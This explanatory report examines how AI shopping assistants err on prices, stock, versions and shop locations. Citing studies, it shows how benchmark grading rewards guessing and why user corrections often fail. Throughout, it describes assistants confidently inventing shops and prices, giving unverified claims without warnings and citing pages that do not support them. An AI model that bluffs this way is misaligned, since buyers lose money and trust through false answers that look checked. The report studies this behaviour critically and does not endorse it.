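The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a test by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence. Product.ai wrote 220 questions about goods such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. It asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity each question five times and collected 8,794 answers.

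For 86% of the questions, the answers contained a repeatable factual conflict, meaning they contradicted each other on something easy to check. The conflicts included different prices and specifications, and old products presented as current. Cawley (2026) reported the result for Tech.co under the headline "AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time".

The 86% is the share of questions with conflicting answers, not the share of wrong answers. Each question went to eight versions of the assistants, and a single version that disagreed with the other seven could create a conflict. If each version independently had a 22% chance of making a repeatable error, and any such error caused a conflict, all eight would be right on only 14% of questions (0.78⁸ ≈ 0.137). The other 86% would have conflicts, even though 78% of answers would be correct.

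The error rate for individual facts could be much lower still. If each answer contained ten checkable facts, each question would have 80 chances for a conflict, and an error rate of about 2.4% per fact would be enough to produce the 86%. These calculations don't give the true error rate because they assume that errors are independent, which is probably false, but they do show that the headline could be wrong by a very large margin. Conflicts were also more common on questions that asked the assistants to compare two products (97%) than on simple factual ones (75%), which is consistent with this explanation because comparisons contain more facts that can conflict.

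Conflicting answers also don't always mean that an assistant is wrong. BeSeenByAI's researchers checked by hand all 38 cases in their test where assistants seemed to give different prices for the same company. In 10 cases, an assistant had the wrong price for the right company, and in 6, it had found another business with the same name. But 17 cases compared different plans or billing periods, 4 were effectively the same price, and 1 was the researchers' own mistake. Only 16 of the 38, or 42%, were clear errors by an assistant. Some of Product.ai's conflicts may have a similar explanation, because laptops come in many configurations. But counting conflicts also misses any error that all the assistants share.

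Product.ai's price results are more useful because it compared the assistants' prices with the current listed prices. Of 913 verifiable price answers, 85% were right and about 137 were wrong, with a median error of $300. Product.ai noted that answers were almost always either exactly right or badly wrong. If the assistants were only a few days behind on ordinary price changes, many of the errors should be small. An error of $300 on a laptop looks more like a sale that has ended, a different amount of storage or last year's model. The last two are product mismatches, which fresher prices would not fix.

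The median also covers only the wrong answers, and many of the products were expensive, so a $300 error is unlikely on the $18.50 bread machine paddle.

Product.ai reported the rate of "costly errors" for several versions: 56% for free Gemini, 54% for paid Gemini, 44% for free Claude, 21% for paid Claude, 17% for paid ChatGPT and 14% for paid Perplexity. These are unlikely to be shares of the 913 price answers, because the overall error rate of 15% would be hard to reach if some versions failed half the time. They are more useful for ranking the assistants than for estimating how often a buyer would lose money. Gemini's poor result is surprising because Google has a huge product database, the Shopping Graph. It suggests that owning such a database does not by itself make the answers accurate.

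Product.ai gains if shoppers distrust general chatbots, because it offers a way to check them. Perplexity responded by stressing its focus on accuracy.

### Tests of availability and location

Smarter Sorting, an American company that classifies products and their ingredients, ran a test that went further toward an actual purchase. *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026) covers 100 products and five assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot. For each product, the researchers asked every assistant, in five steps, whether the product was a good choice, what its exact name and version were, what it contained, whether it could be delivered in the US by a given date, and how to complete the purchase.

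The assistants fully succeeded on 28.2% of the steps, ranging from 13.6% for the worst platform to 43.4% for the best. Availability was the most striking weakness, with a failure rate of 52.7%.

That step was demanding because the question asked for a retailer, the stock status, the price and a shipping estimate. If an answer had to get all four right, and each was independently right 83% of the time, about 53% of answers would fail. The high failure rate is closer to the chance that a buyer could not rely on the whole offer, which is arguably what matters. It does not show that assistants were wrong about stock itself more than half the time.

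The overall success rates are less informative about ordinary shopping. Half of the products were in categories with safety or environmental regulations, and one step asked for a full list of ingredients with any regulated ones highlighted. An assistant could name the right product at the right price and still fail that step. The steps were also sequential, so a mistake about the product's version could make every later step wrong. Confusion between versions, such as the wrong size or shade, was the most common type of error, with 234 cases.

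In Smarter Sorting's test, ChatGPT and Copilot, which receive structured data from merchants, did much better than assistants that relied mainly on web pages. This is weak evidence for feeds, because the test covered only five platforms, which differ in many other ways. The checkout step also favored assistants with merchant partnerships, and since it made up a fifth of the test, it could account for up to 20 of the 30 percentage points between the best and worst platforms. Smarter Sorting sells the kind of verified product data it recommends as the remedy, and it used some of its own data to mark the answers. All five assistants have received newer models since the test.

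Correct stock information for a local shop is of little use if the assistant gives the wrong address. Searchable, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers. Retail Focus reports that the assistants answered 98% of the questions and that one answer in 16 was false. The most common error was a wrong postcode, in about one answer in ten. The median distance between the real shop and the wrong location was just over a kilometer, but 15% of the wrong locations were at least 20 miles away. If the one-in-ten figure refers to answers about location, about 1.5% of those answers would send the buyer to a place at least 20 miles from the shop.

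Searchable also found that 64% of the businesses had at least one false fact in the answers about them. This is consistent with an error rate of one in 16 answers. If errors were independent, a business with about 16 answers would have a 64% chance of at least one mistake. About one website answer in 15 pointed to a dead link, a lookalike or a different business, but Searchable did not test stock availability.

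### Last year's model at today's price

Sometimes the price and stock are correct but the product is out of date. In *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past*, a November 2025 Verge article reposted by the website Digitpatrox, a journalist asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot for a good smartwatch to use with an Android phone, the Nothing CMF Phone 1. All four suggested older models without making clear that newer ones existed.

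ChatGPT took about ten minutes to recommend the Garmin Vivoactive 5, although Garmin already sold the Vivoactive 6, which has more storage and better GPS. Gemini compared three watches from 2022 and 2023, including the Google Pixel Watch 2, although Google had already released the Pixel Watch 4. Perplexity suggested the Pixel Watch 4, but also a Samsung watch from 2021. Copilot recommended the CMF Watch Pro 2, made by the same company as the phone, rather than the Watch Pro 3.

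When the journalist asked instead for the best "current" smartwatches, all four assistants listed the Watch Pro 3, though they still included older watches. They could evidently find the new model all along, which suggests that the fault lay more in how they chose products than in missing data. The journalist thought that newer watches might be passed over because they have fewer reviews.

Another possible cause, according to OpenAI's help page, is that ChatGPT chooses which products to show partly by considering what the model wrote before it received any new search results. That text is based only on the model's training, which covers the 2023 watches far better than the 2025 ones. A feed can then supply today's price for a two-year-old watch, and everything the buyer can check on the product page would be correct.

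Stock data can also lead assistants to recommend older products. In one case Amplifying found, Google recommended a refurbished 2020 MacBook Air over the 2025 version, although both were in the same price range. Amplifying attributes this to the Shopping Graph favoring products that merchants have available.

These examples come from assistants that newer models have replaced, and The Verge's test was one person asking about one kind of product. An older watch can also be a sensible purchase if it costs less. But an assistant that favored current products would steer the owner of the BM-210 away from the only part that fits. In both cases, the assistant needs to tell the buyer which version it is recommending and how that version relates to the others.

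### Products that feeds leave out

Feeds work best for new products from merchants with well-organized catalogs. OpenAI accepts direct feeds only from approved partners, and its standard upload covers only the United States. Shops on Shopify don't have to apply, because Shopify already passes their product data to ChatGPT. This includes many small businesses, but a parts dealer with an old website on a different system would have to apply or be left out.

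These gaps affect rare products most. If 30% of shops supply a feed, the chance that a product is missing from every feed is about 3% when ten shops sell it (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028) and 70% when only one does. An assistant that relied on feeds alone would seldom miss a popular pair of headphones, but it would probably miss the last BM-210 paddle. It might also conclude that nobody sells the part, when it has established only that no merchant with a feed does.

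OpenAI's feed format accepts second-hand products, but an item may be treated as new if the merchant leaves the condition blank. Most used items are also one of a kind, so a single sale makes the listing wrong until the next feed update. A shop with 500 new paddles, by contrast, can sell ten a day and still have a correct feed.

For merchants that let ChatGPT handle checkout, OpenAI's protocol includes a much better check. At the time of purchase, ChatGPT sends the merchant's server a list of the items, and the server replies with the current price, tax and delivery options, or with an error if something is out of stock. This also solves the problem of unpredictable delivery charges and taxes. An assistant could make the same kind of request before recommending a product, so that buyers would not find out at checkout that it had sold out. However, only merchants that have connected their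 systems to ChatGPT can reply.

For everyone else, the assistant can open the live page just before answering and tell the user when it did so. A buyer who sees only "in stock" cannot tell whether the assistant checked two minutes ago or relied on a page saved in March. When a merchant's feed lists the stock status as unknown, the assistant should tell the user that too.

### Telephoning the shop

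A phone call can reach the small shops that feeds miss, if they answer, and an employee can check the shelf during the call. In November 2025, a journalist at The Verge tried Google's "Call for me" feature, which phones local shops to ask whether they have a product. The feature was available in the Google app but not in Gemini, and the journalist had to add "near me" or "nearby" to the search. After 15 minutes, Google reported by email that none of the shops it had called sold Garmin smartwatches.

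The result was disappointing but not necessarily inaccurate. If the employees were right, the calls established that particular shops did not have the product, which a web search often cannot establish. The system chose the wrong shops to call. A better one would have used store listings to find shops that sell Garmin products and phoned only those.

Google has since expanded automated calling. *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026) describes an experimental feature for Pixel 11 owners in which Gemini works through phone menus and waits on hold. *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* (Southern, 2026) reports that Ask Maps also began to find appointments and call local businesses in November 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often these services reach an employee, ask about the right product and report the reply correctly,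 so it is hard to say whether automated calling works better than it did in 2025.

Calling shops could be especially useful for finding the bread-machine paddle. If each of ten appliance repair shops has a 5% chance of having one in a drawer, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. Few people would make ten calls for an $18.50 part, but software might. It would have to give the model number and ask the employee to check, because someone who hears only "a bread machine paddle" could easily say yes to the wrong one.

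## Why unverified claims are stated with confidence

An assistant that has searched for the BM-210 paddle and found nothing often names a shop anyway, as confidently as if it had checked, instead of telling the owner that it found nothing. The best explanation so far is that most tests of language models reward guessing and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so companies that train models to do well on these tests also train them to guess. This is only a partial explanation, because current models differ widely in how often they guess. Fluent prose, prices and citations add to the problem because they look the same whether or not a claim has any support.

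### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues traced confident errors to two stages of training. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Nature published a later version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn some facts from patterns, such as how to spell a word. Other facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, where knowing a thousand people's does not help anyone work out the next person's. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a model imitates its training text well, its error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the text, apart from small correction terms. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once,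 the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

Which small shop stocks a given spare part is also an arbitrary fact, and the web may mention it once or never. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give an example that resembles an invented shop in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested, among other answers, "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", an organization that does not exist.

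The second stage of training turns the model into an assistant and should teach it to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even a very unlikely guess scores higher on average than abstaining.

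Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 3 more right and ranks higher with 73, although 27 of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still have scored lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

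This kind of grading also favors precise guesses. When a model has no record of someone's birthday, answering "sometime in autumn" earns no credit, but "September 30" might be right. Similarly, a test that requires an exact price gives no credit for "probably under $30", so training on such tests favors stating an exact figure such as $18.50.

Searching the web reduces how much a model has to guess, but the same grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, adds that some real questions are unanswerable however good a model's search is. "Who sells a new BM-210 paddle?" may be one of them in practice.

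### How sure an assistant should be

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors and stating the penalty in the question. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes *t* the exact point at which guessing starts to pay. A guess with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

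*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The score is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out both sides gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, and the *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing pay above a confidence of two-thirds.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
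|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalties to the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if every other test rewarded bluffing.

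A buyer can use the same reasoning with money instead of points. If a right answer is worth *G* dollars to the buyer and a wrong one costs *L*, a recommendation is worth having only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose a correct recommendation saves the bread machine's owner $10 worth of searching. The costs below are also invented.

| What goes wrong | Cost to the buyer | How sure the assistant should be |
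|---|---|---|
| The link is dead | $0.50 of time | 5% |
| The paddle does not fit | $30, including return postage | 75% |
| The shop is fraudulent | $150 and a new bank card | 94% |

An assistant should therefore require more confidence for some claims in an answer than for others. It can reasonably offer a link that may not work, since the buyer will find out in seconds, but it should be very sure before it vouches for an unfamiliar seller. Naming no shop is usually better for the buyer than naming a fraudulent one, but both answers would score zero on an ordinary right-or-wrong test.

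The table applies to a buyer who acts on the answer without checking it. If the assistant adds that it could not confirm the seller is genuine, a careful buyer will check first and may lose ten minutes rather than $150. Because the warning makes an error less harmful, the assistant needs less confidence to mention the shop. Podqi's test showed, however, that assistants seldom give such warnings.

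### Objections to the argument

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is close to its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are correct, then with a penalty of 3 it will answer every time and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but less well after the second. A convincing scam page can also make a model overconfident about a shop, and better scoring would do little to prevent that error.

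Some researchers doubt that any change in scoring can solve the problem. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, argues that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are not inevitable, because someone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This reply is correct but rather weak, since nobody would want such a system as a shopping assistant. A model that answers questions about almost anything will probably always make some errors, but it can make far fewer by abstaining more often, which is what matters for buyers.

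The theory also fits shopping answers less well than it fits questions about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, however small or large. By this standard, an answer that gets the price wrong by 50 cents is as bad as one that recommends a fraudulent seller. They also leave out what the user meant but did not say. If the owner asks only for "a paddle for my Norvane", the best response is to ask which model it is, but a test that grades answers as right or wrong has no way to score that question.

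Perhaps the most serious objection is that the proof is about tests, and companies do not have to train their models to maximize test scores. They can penalize false answers in training, however public benchmarks score those answers. Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and placing much of the blame on tests is convenient for a company that makes models. If benchmarks were the whole explanation, models from rival companies should guess about equally often, because they compete on many of the same benchmarks.

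### How often current models guess

Some models guess more often than others, according to a test called AA-Omniscience. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis created it partly to counter the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that not penalizing wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The test's main score therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and abstentions count as zero.

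The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures guessing more directly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

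Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it guessed on 59% instead of abstaining. This does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and abstains on 16 questions, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. A model with a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers and abstains on 38 questions, so about 3% of its answers are wrong.

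These differences are strong evidence that companies can reduce guessing if they choose to, even while most benchmarks reward it. OpenAI's model had the highest rate of the four, more than a year after OpenAI researchers explained the incentive to guess. However, a model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer questions it would have answered correctly.

A model that often guesses can still do well on the test's main score if it knows enough. On a results page from fall 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, so its score implies that it answered about 24% of questions incorrectly (67 − 24 = 43). It therefore guessed on roughly 73% of the questions it did not get right (24 of every 33).

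The main score would discourage this more strongly if it subtracted more than one point for an error. In the formula from Kalai and colleagues, a penalty of 1 corresponds to *t* = 0.5, so a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −5 (67 − 3 × 24). A model told about the larger penalty would presumably abstain more, but the example shows how much a ranking depends on the penalty for errors. Someone buying an $18.50 part from an unknown shop probably wants a confidence threshold well above 50%.

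Models have improved on the main score. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

OpenAI publishes a much lower number that it also calls a hallucination rate. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers represented its best estimate of the models' performance.

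The 2% and 59% rates could be consistent because they measure different things. If OpenAI's figure is a share of all answers, a model that lacks the answer to 3% of people's questions and guesses on 59% of those would give wrong guesses in just under 2% of all its answers. That average would look reassuring, but it would be a poor guide to the model's accuracy on rare products, where it is most likely to lack the answer.

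### Guessing with search switched on

AA-Omniscience tests what models learned in training, without search, whereas a shopping assistant usually searches. The 59% therefore indicates what the model tends to do when it lacks the answer, not how often ChatGPT invents shops. Search makes that situation less common but doesn't eliminate it. In BeSeenByAI's test, which is closer to shopping, most answers gave a price for websites that showed none, even with search on.

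An older test found the same behavior in assistants that could search. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took 200 excerpts from news articles and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

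ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its errors (89%) came without any warning. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more questions correctly than the free ones but also made more errors, because they declined less often. Right-or-wrong grading encourages this trade-off. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered, even though none of the publishers had blocked its crawler.

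Newer models have since replaced all eight tools in this test, the researchers tried each excerpt only once per tool, and few people use an assistant to trace a quotation. The test is still useful because the right answers were easy to find by other means, so unanswerable questions can't explain the tools' failure to indicate uncertainty.

### How the form of an answer adds confidence

A language model writes a guess as fluently as a fact, because its fluency doesn't depend on having evidence. A shop assistant who is unsure whether a part is in stock will often hesitate or go and look, but a model's written answer shows no doubt unless the model states it. Columbia Journalism Review warns that this authoritative conversational tone makes it hard for users to tell right answers from wrong ones.

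Product cards, the small panels that show a picture, name, price and shop, can strengthen the impression of certainty. A card looks the same however old its price is, and a buyer who looks only at the cards will miss any warning in the text that prices may have changed.

Citations are probably the most persuasive part of an answer, since they suggest that the claim can be checked and that the assistant has already checked it. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a BBC report which found that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted brand, "even if it's incorrect". But in the Tow Center's test, DeepSeek attributed 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Amani and colleagues also found misplaced citations in everyday conversations.

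For example, an answer might state that Brackwell & Tarn has the BM-210 paddle in stock for $18.50 and link to a repair forum. The forum is real and well known, but the member who mentioned the shop was discussing a different part. A buyer who recognizes the forum's name may not open the link, and the citation then makes them more confident about the fit, stock and price, none of which the page supports.

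Praise in the text can be equally misleading. In the test by CHOICE, ChatGPT also praised the Ninja AF160, an air fryer that had come third-worst of 37 models at cooking frozen fries, with a score of 60%. The recommendation was not absurd, because the machine did reasonably well on some other dishes. But buyers could not tell from the enthusiastic wording that ChatGPT had not compared test results.

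### What confident or wrong advice does to buyers

People can become more confident when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026, describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with a total of 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants who received wrong AI advice answered correctly a third as often and were more than twice as sure they were right.

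The researchers chose difficult questions, and the advice was systematically wrong, so the size of the effect does not apply to shopping. Buyers can also open the product page, and most of the shoppers in IAB's study did check. The effect is more likely to appear where checking is hard, such as when a buyer needs to know whether an unfamiliar shop is honest or an old part will fit.

The University of California San Diego study *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) used language models to summarize product reviews and news interviews. The summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26% of cases. Seventy people then read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read the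 summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. Both the paper and the university describe this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

The researchers deliberately chose reviews whose tone the model had changed drastically, so the result shows how strongly a distorted summary can influence buyers, not how much summaries influence them on average. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports that four models turned a negative Amazon review into a positive summary only 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. If only those summaries affected purchases, and each raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average increase would be less than one point.

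The summaries did not lean toward praise overall, either. Across all the changes in that version, GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of the Amazon reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative. Two of the other models were also fairly balanced, and Phi-3-mini made reviews more negative more than twice as often as it made them more positive. All four models were small or already old, so the more lasting lesson is probably that buyers respond to a summary's tone and cannot notice that it has changed unless they read the original.

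*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment published in August 2026 and led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers gave 590 consumers in 15 European countries a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product either accurately or with invented information. Those who read the false recommendation scored an average of 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had fallen short of their expectations, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate one.

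The wrong answer seemed to affect people's intentions by lowering their trust. People who felt let down became more skeptical and thought the assistant less competent, and those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to keep using it or buy the product. Once the statistical model accounted for this adjustment, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on their intentions. However, the participants were online volunteers who reported what they would do rather than spending any money.

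Readers of the false scenario felt let down, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. Many real errors are harder to notice. A dead link damages trust immediately, while someone who buys a mediocre air fryer may never learn that it did badly in tests. Buyers therefore put more pressure on companies to fix visible errors than hidden ones, even when the hidden ones do more harm.

*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which shoppers rejected about six in ten of the products assistants suggested. This offers some protection against bad advice, but people reject products for many reasons, such as taste and price, so it does not show that they can identify false claims.

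Some participants in the European experiment also saw a notice meant to make the system more transparent, but it did not significantly reduce their sense of being let down by a wrong answer. In 25 interviews before the experiment, people who had encountered AI errors while shopping generally cared more about changes that would prevent another false answer than about apologies and broad explanations. The researchers did not test which changes would restore trust.

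## Why telling the assistant it is wrong often fails to fix the answer

When the owner of the BM-210 writes "that shop doesn't exist", the assistant will probably apologize and name another shop. The new shop may be no better, because the complaint rules out one shop without adding any information about where to find the paddle. Nobody seems to have measured how often a second answer about where to buy something is also wrong. But in tests of other tasks, models often recover poorly from an early mistake, search tools handle exclusions badly, and a bare "wrong" helps much less than an explanation.

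### What the model has to work with

Each time the user writes, the assistant's software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model writes the next reply. After the complaint, that conversation contains the original request, the answer recommending Brackwell & Tarn, the words "that shop doesn't exist" and possibly the old search results. Unless the assistant searches again, the model has no new information about who sells the paddle.

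An assistant may not search again when a user says its answer is wrong. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of turns, Grok in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%. The study did not look at complaints separately, and the rate for a complaint about a shop is probably much higher, because these figures cover requests of every kind and include older conversations, when assistants searched less. Still, a user who writes "that shop doesn't exist" hasn't asked for a search, and the model can reply with only an apology.

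If the assistant does search, most of its query will come from earlier in the conversation. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in a turn's first queries to the conversation history and about 30% to the latest message, with some terms appearing in both. The assistant needs the history here because the complaint doesn't mention a paddle, but the history also includes the wrong answer. The assistant might search for "Brackwell & Tarn Spares", which would check whether the shop exists but not find a seller. It might repeat "BM-210 kneading paddle", the search that has already failed. Or it might try "BM-210 paddle not Brackwell & Tarn", which can bring back pages about that same shop. A search for the part number would be more promising, but the owner hasn't given one.

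### A complaint rules out only one answer

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody sells the paddle and a 50% chance that exactly one of 20 shops does, so that each shop has an equal 2.5% chance of selling it. If the owner rules out one shop, the chance for each of the others rises to 2.6%, and the chance that nobody sells the paddle rises to 51%. After ten rejected shops, those chances are 3.3% and 67%. The complaints make any particular remaining shop only slightly more likely and mostly support the answer "I could not find one", which an assistant never gives if it keeps offering names.

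*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Johns Hopkins University, measured how much it helps to tell a model only that it is wrong. The researchers asked models questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and let them try again up to ten times. In one version, the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" In another, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the model's mistake without revealing the answer. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73% with explanations and about 47% without. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it solved about 97% with explanations and about 86% without.

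The models did not fully use even good feedback. On the AIME problems, the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the level they could have reached by acting on all of it. On multiple-choice questions, a model told only that its answer is wrong can simply try the other options until it finds the right one, but many models kept returning to the same one or two choices.

These models are now old, and they were not searching the web. The test was also easier than shopping in one respect, because it stopped as soon as a model gave the right answer. A shopper has to check every new suggestion without knowing whether a right answer exists.

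### Earlier mistakes stay in the conversation

The user has disputed only the shop's name, so the conversation still contains the $18.50 price, the claim that the paddle is in stock and the assumption that somebody makes new ones. A model that writes its next reply to fit this text may give the same price and assurances for a different shop.

The best-known evidence that early mistakes persist comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Models received each task both in a single message and in a conversation where a simulated user revealed one detail at a time. For example, the conversational version of an arithmetic problem about making snowballs began with only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages gave the number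 Jay could make in an hour, the number he needed and how quickly they melted.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores were 39% lower when the details arrived gradually. Rewording the tasks explains little of this drop, because models kept about 95% of their original score when given the same reworded details as a list in one message. The models mostly became less consistent. Scores on their better attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between their better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled.

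Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on what they had written. An assistant does something similar when it names a shop before it has evidence for one. However, the simulated users added details rather than telling the model it was wrong, and none of the tasks involved searching the web, so the 39% does not measure how often a correction fails.

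In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that the drop is real but dispute the explanation. They argue that models fail because they misread what the user wants, rather than because they can't do the task. They also report a method that substantially reduces the loss. If they are right, interpreting short messages better could help a great deal. For example, "That shop doesn't exist" could mean "check your sources", "find me another shop" or "tell me if nobody sells this", and each calls for a different response.

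The loss is smaller with retrieval but does not disappear. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations in which ten models answered factual questions, mostly with the help of one of seven search methods. When the clues came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 11.7% if the system searched using all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest one. This suggests that a correction such as "that shop doesn't exist" would make a poor search query by itself.

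For four of the seven search methods in this experiment, the whole loss came from rewording the question as a series of conversational clues. Spreading the clues over several messages recovered a little of that loss, because each message triggered a new search that could find pages the others had missed. But even when the searches for both versions of a question found all the necessary evidence, the models scored 11.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, in the conversation than with the single question.

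Newer models vary widely in how much their average scores drop in conversation, and strong models do not automatically avoid the drop. In Handa and Azad's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores overall but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, but its results became much less consistent from one run to the next.

Correcting an assistant is perhaps more like changing a request than explaining it gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users revised earlier details or switched to another task, using models that included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to a single message. Search was one of the two areas with particularly large losses, even though the longer conversations gave the models more chances to use their tools. This is the most relevant recent evidence that the problem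 did not end with the models of 2025, but the tests did not include users who reject an answer as false.

### Searching for "not this shop"

Many search systems convert the query and each page into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the text is about. They then return the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The word "not" may hardly change a query's embedding, even though it reverses what the user is asking for. The query "BM-210 paddle, but not from Brackwell & Tarn" is still largely about Brackwell & Tarn, so the shop's own page can be one of the closest matches.

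*NevIR* (2023), a test by Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, uses pairs of nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each passage, and a system passes only if it ranks the right passage higher both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that most of the original systems did no better than chance. A system fails a pair if it prefers the same passage for both questions, so it can easily do worse than chance.

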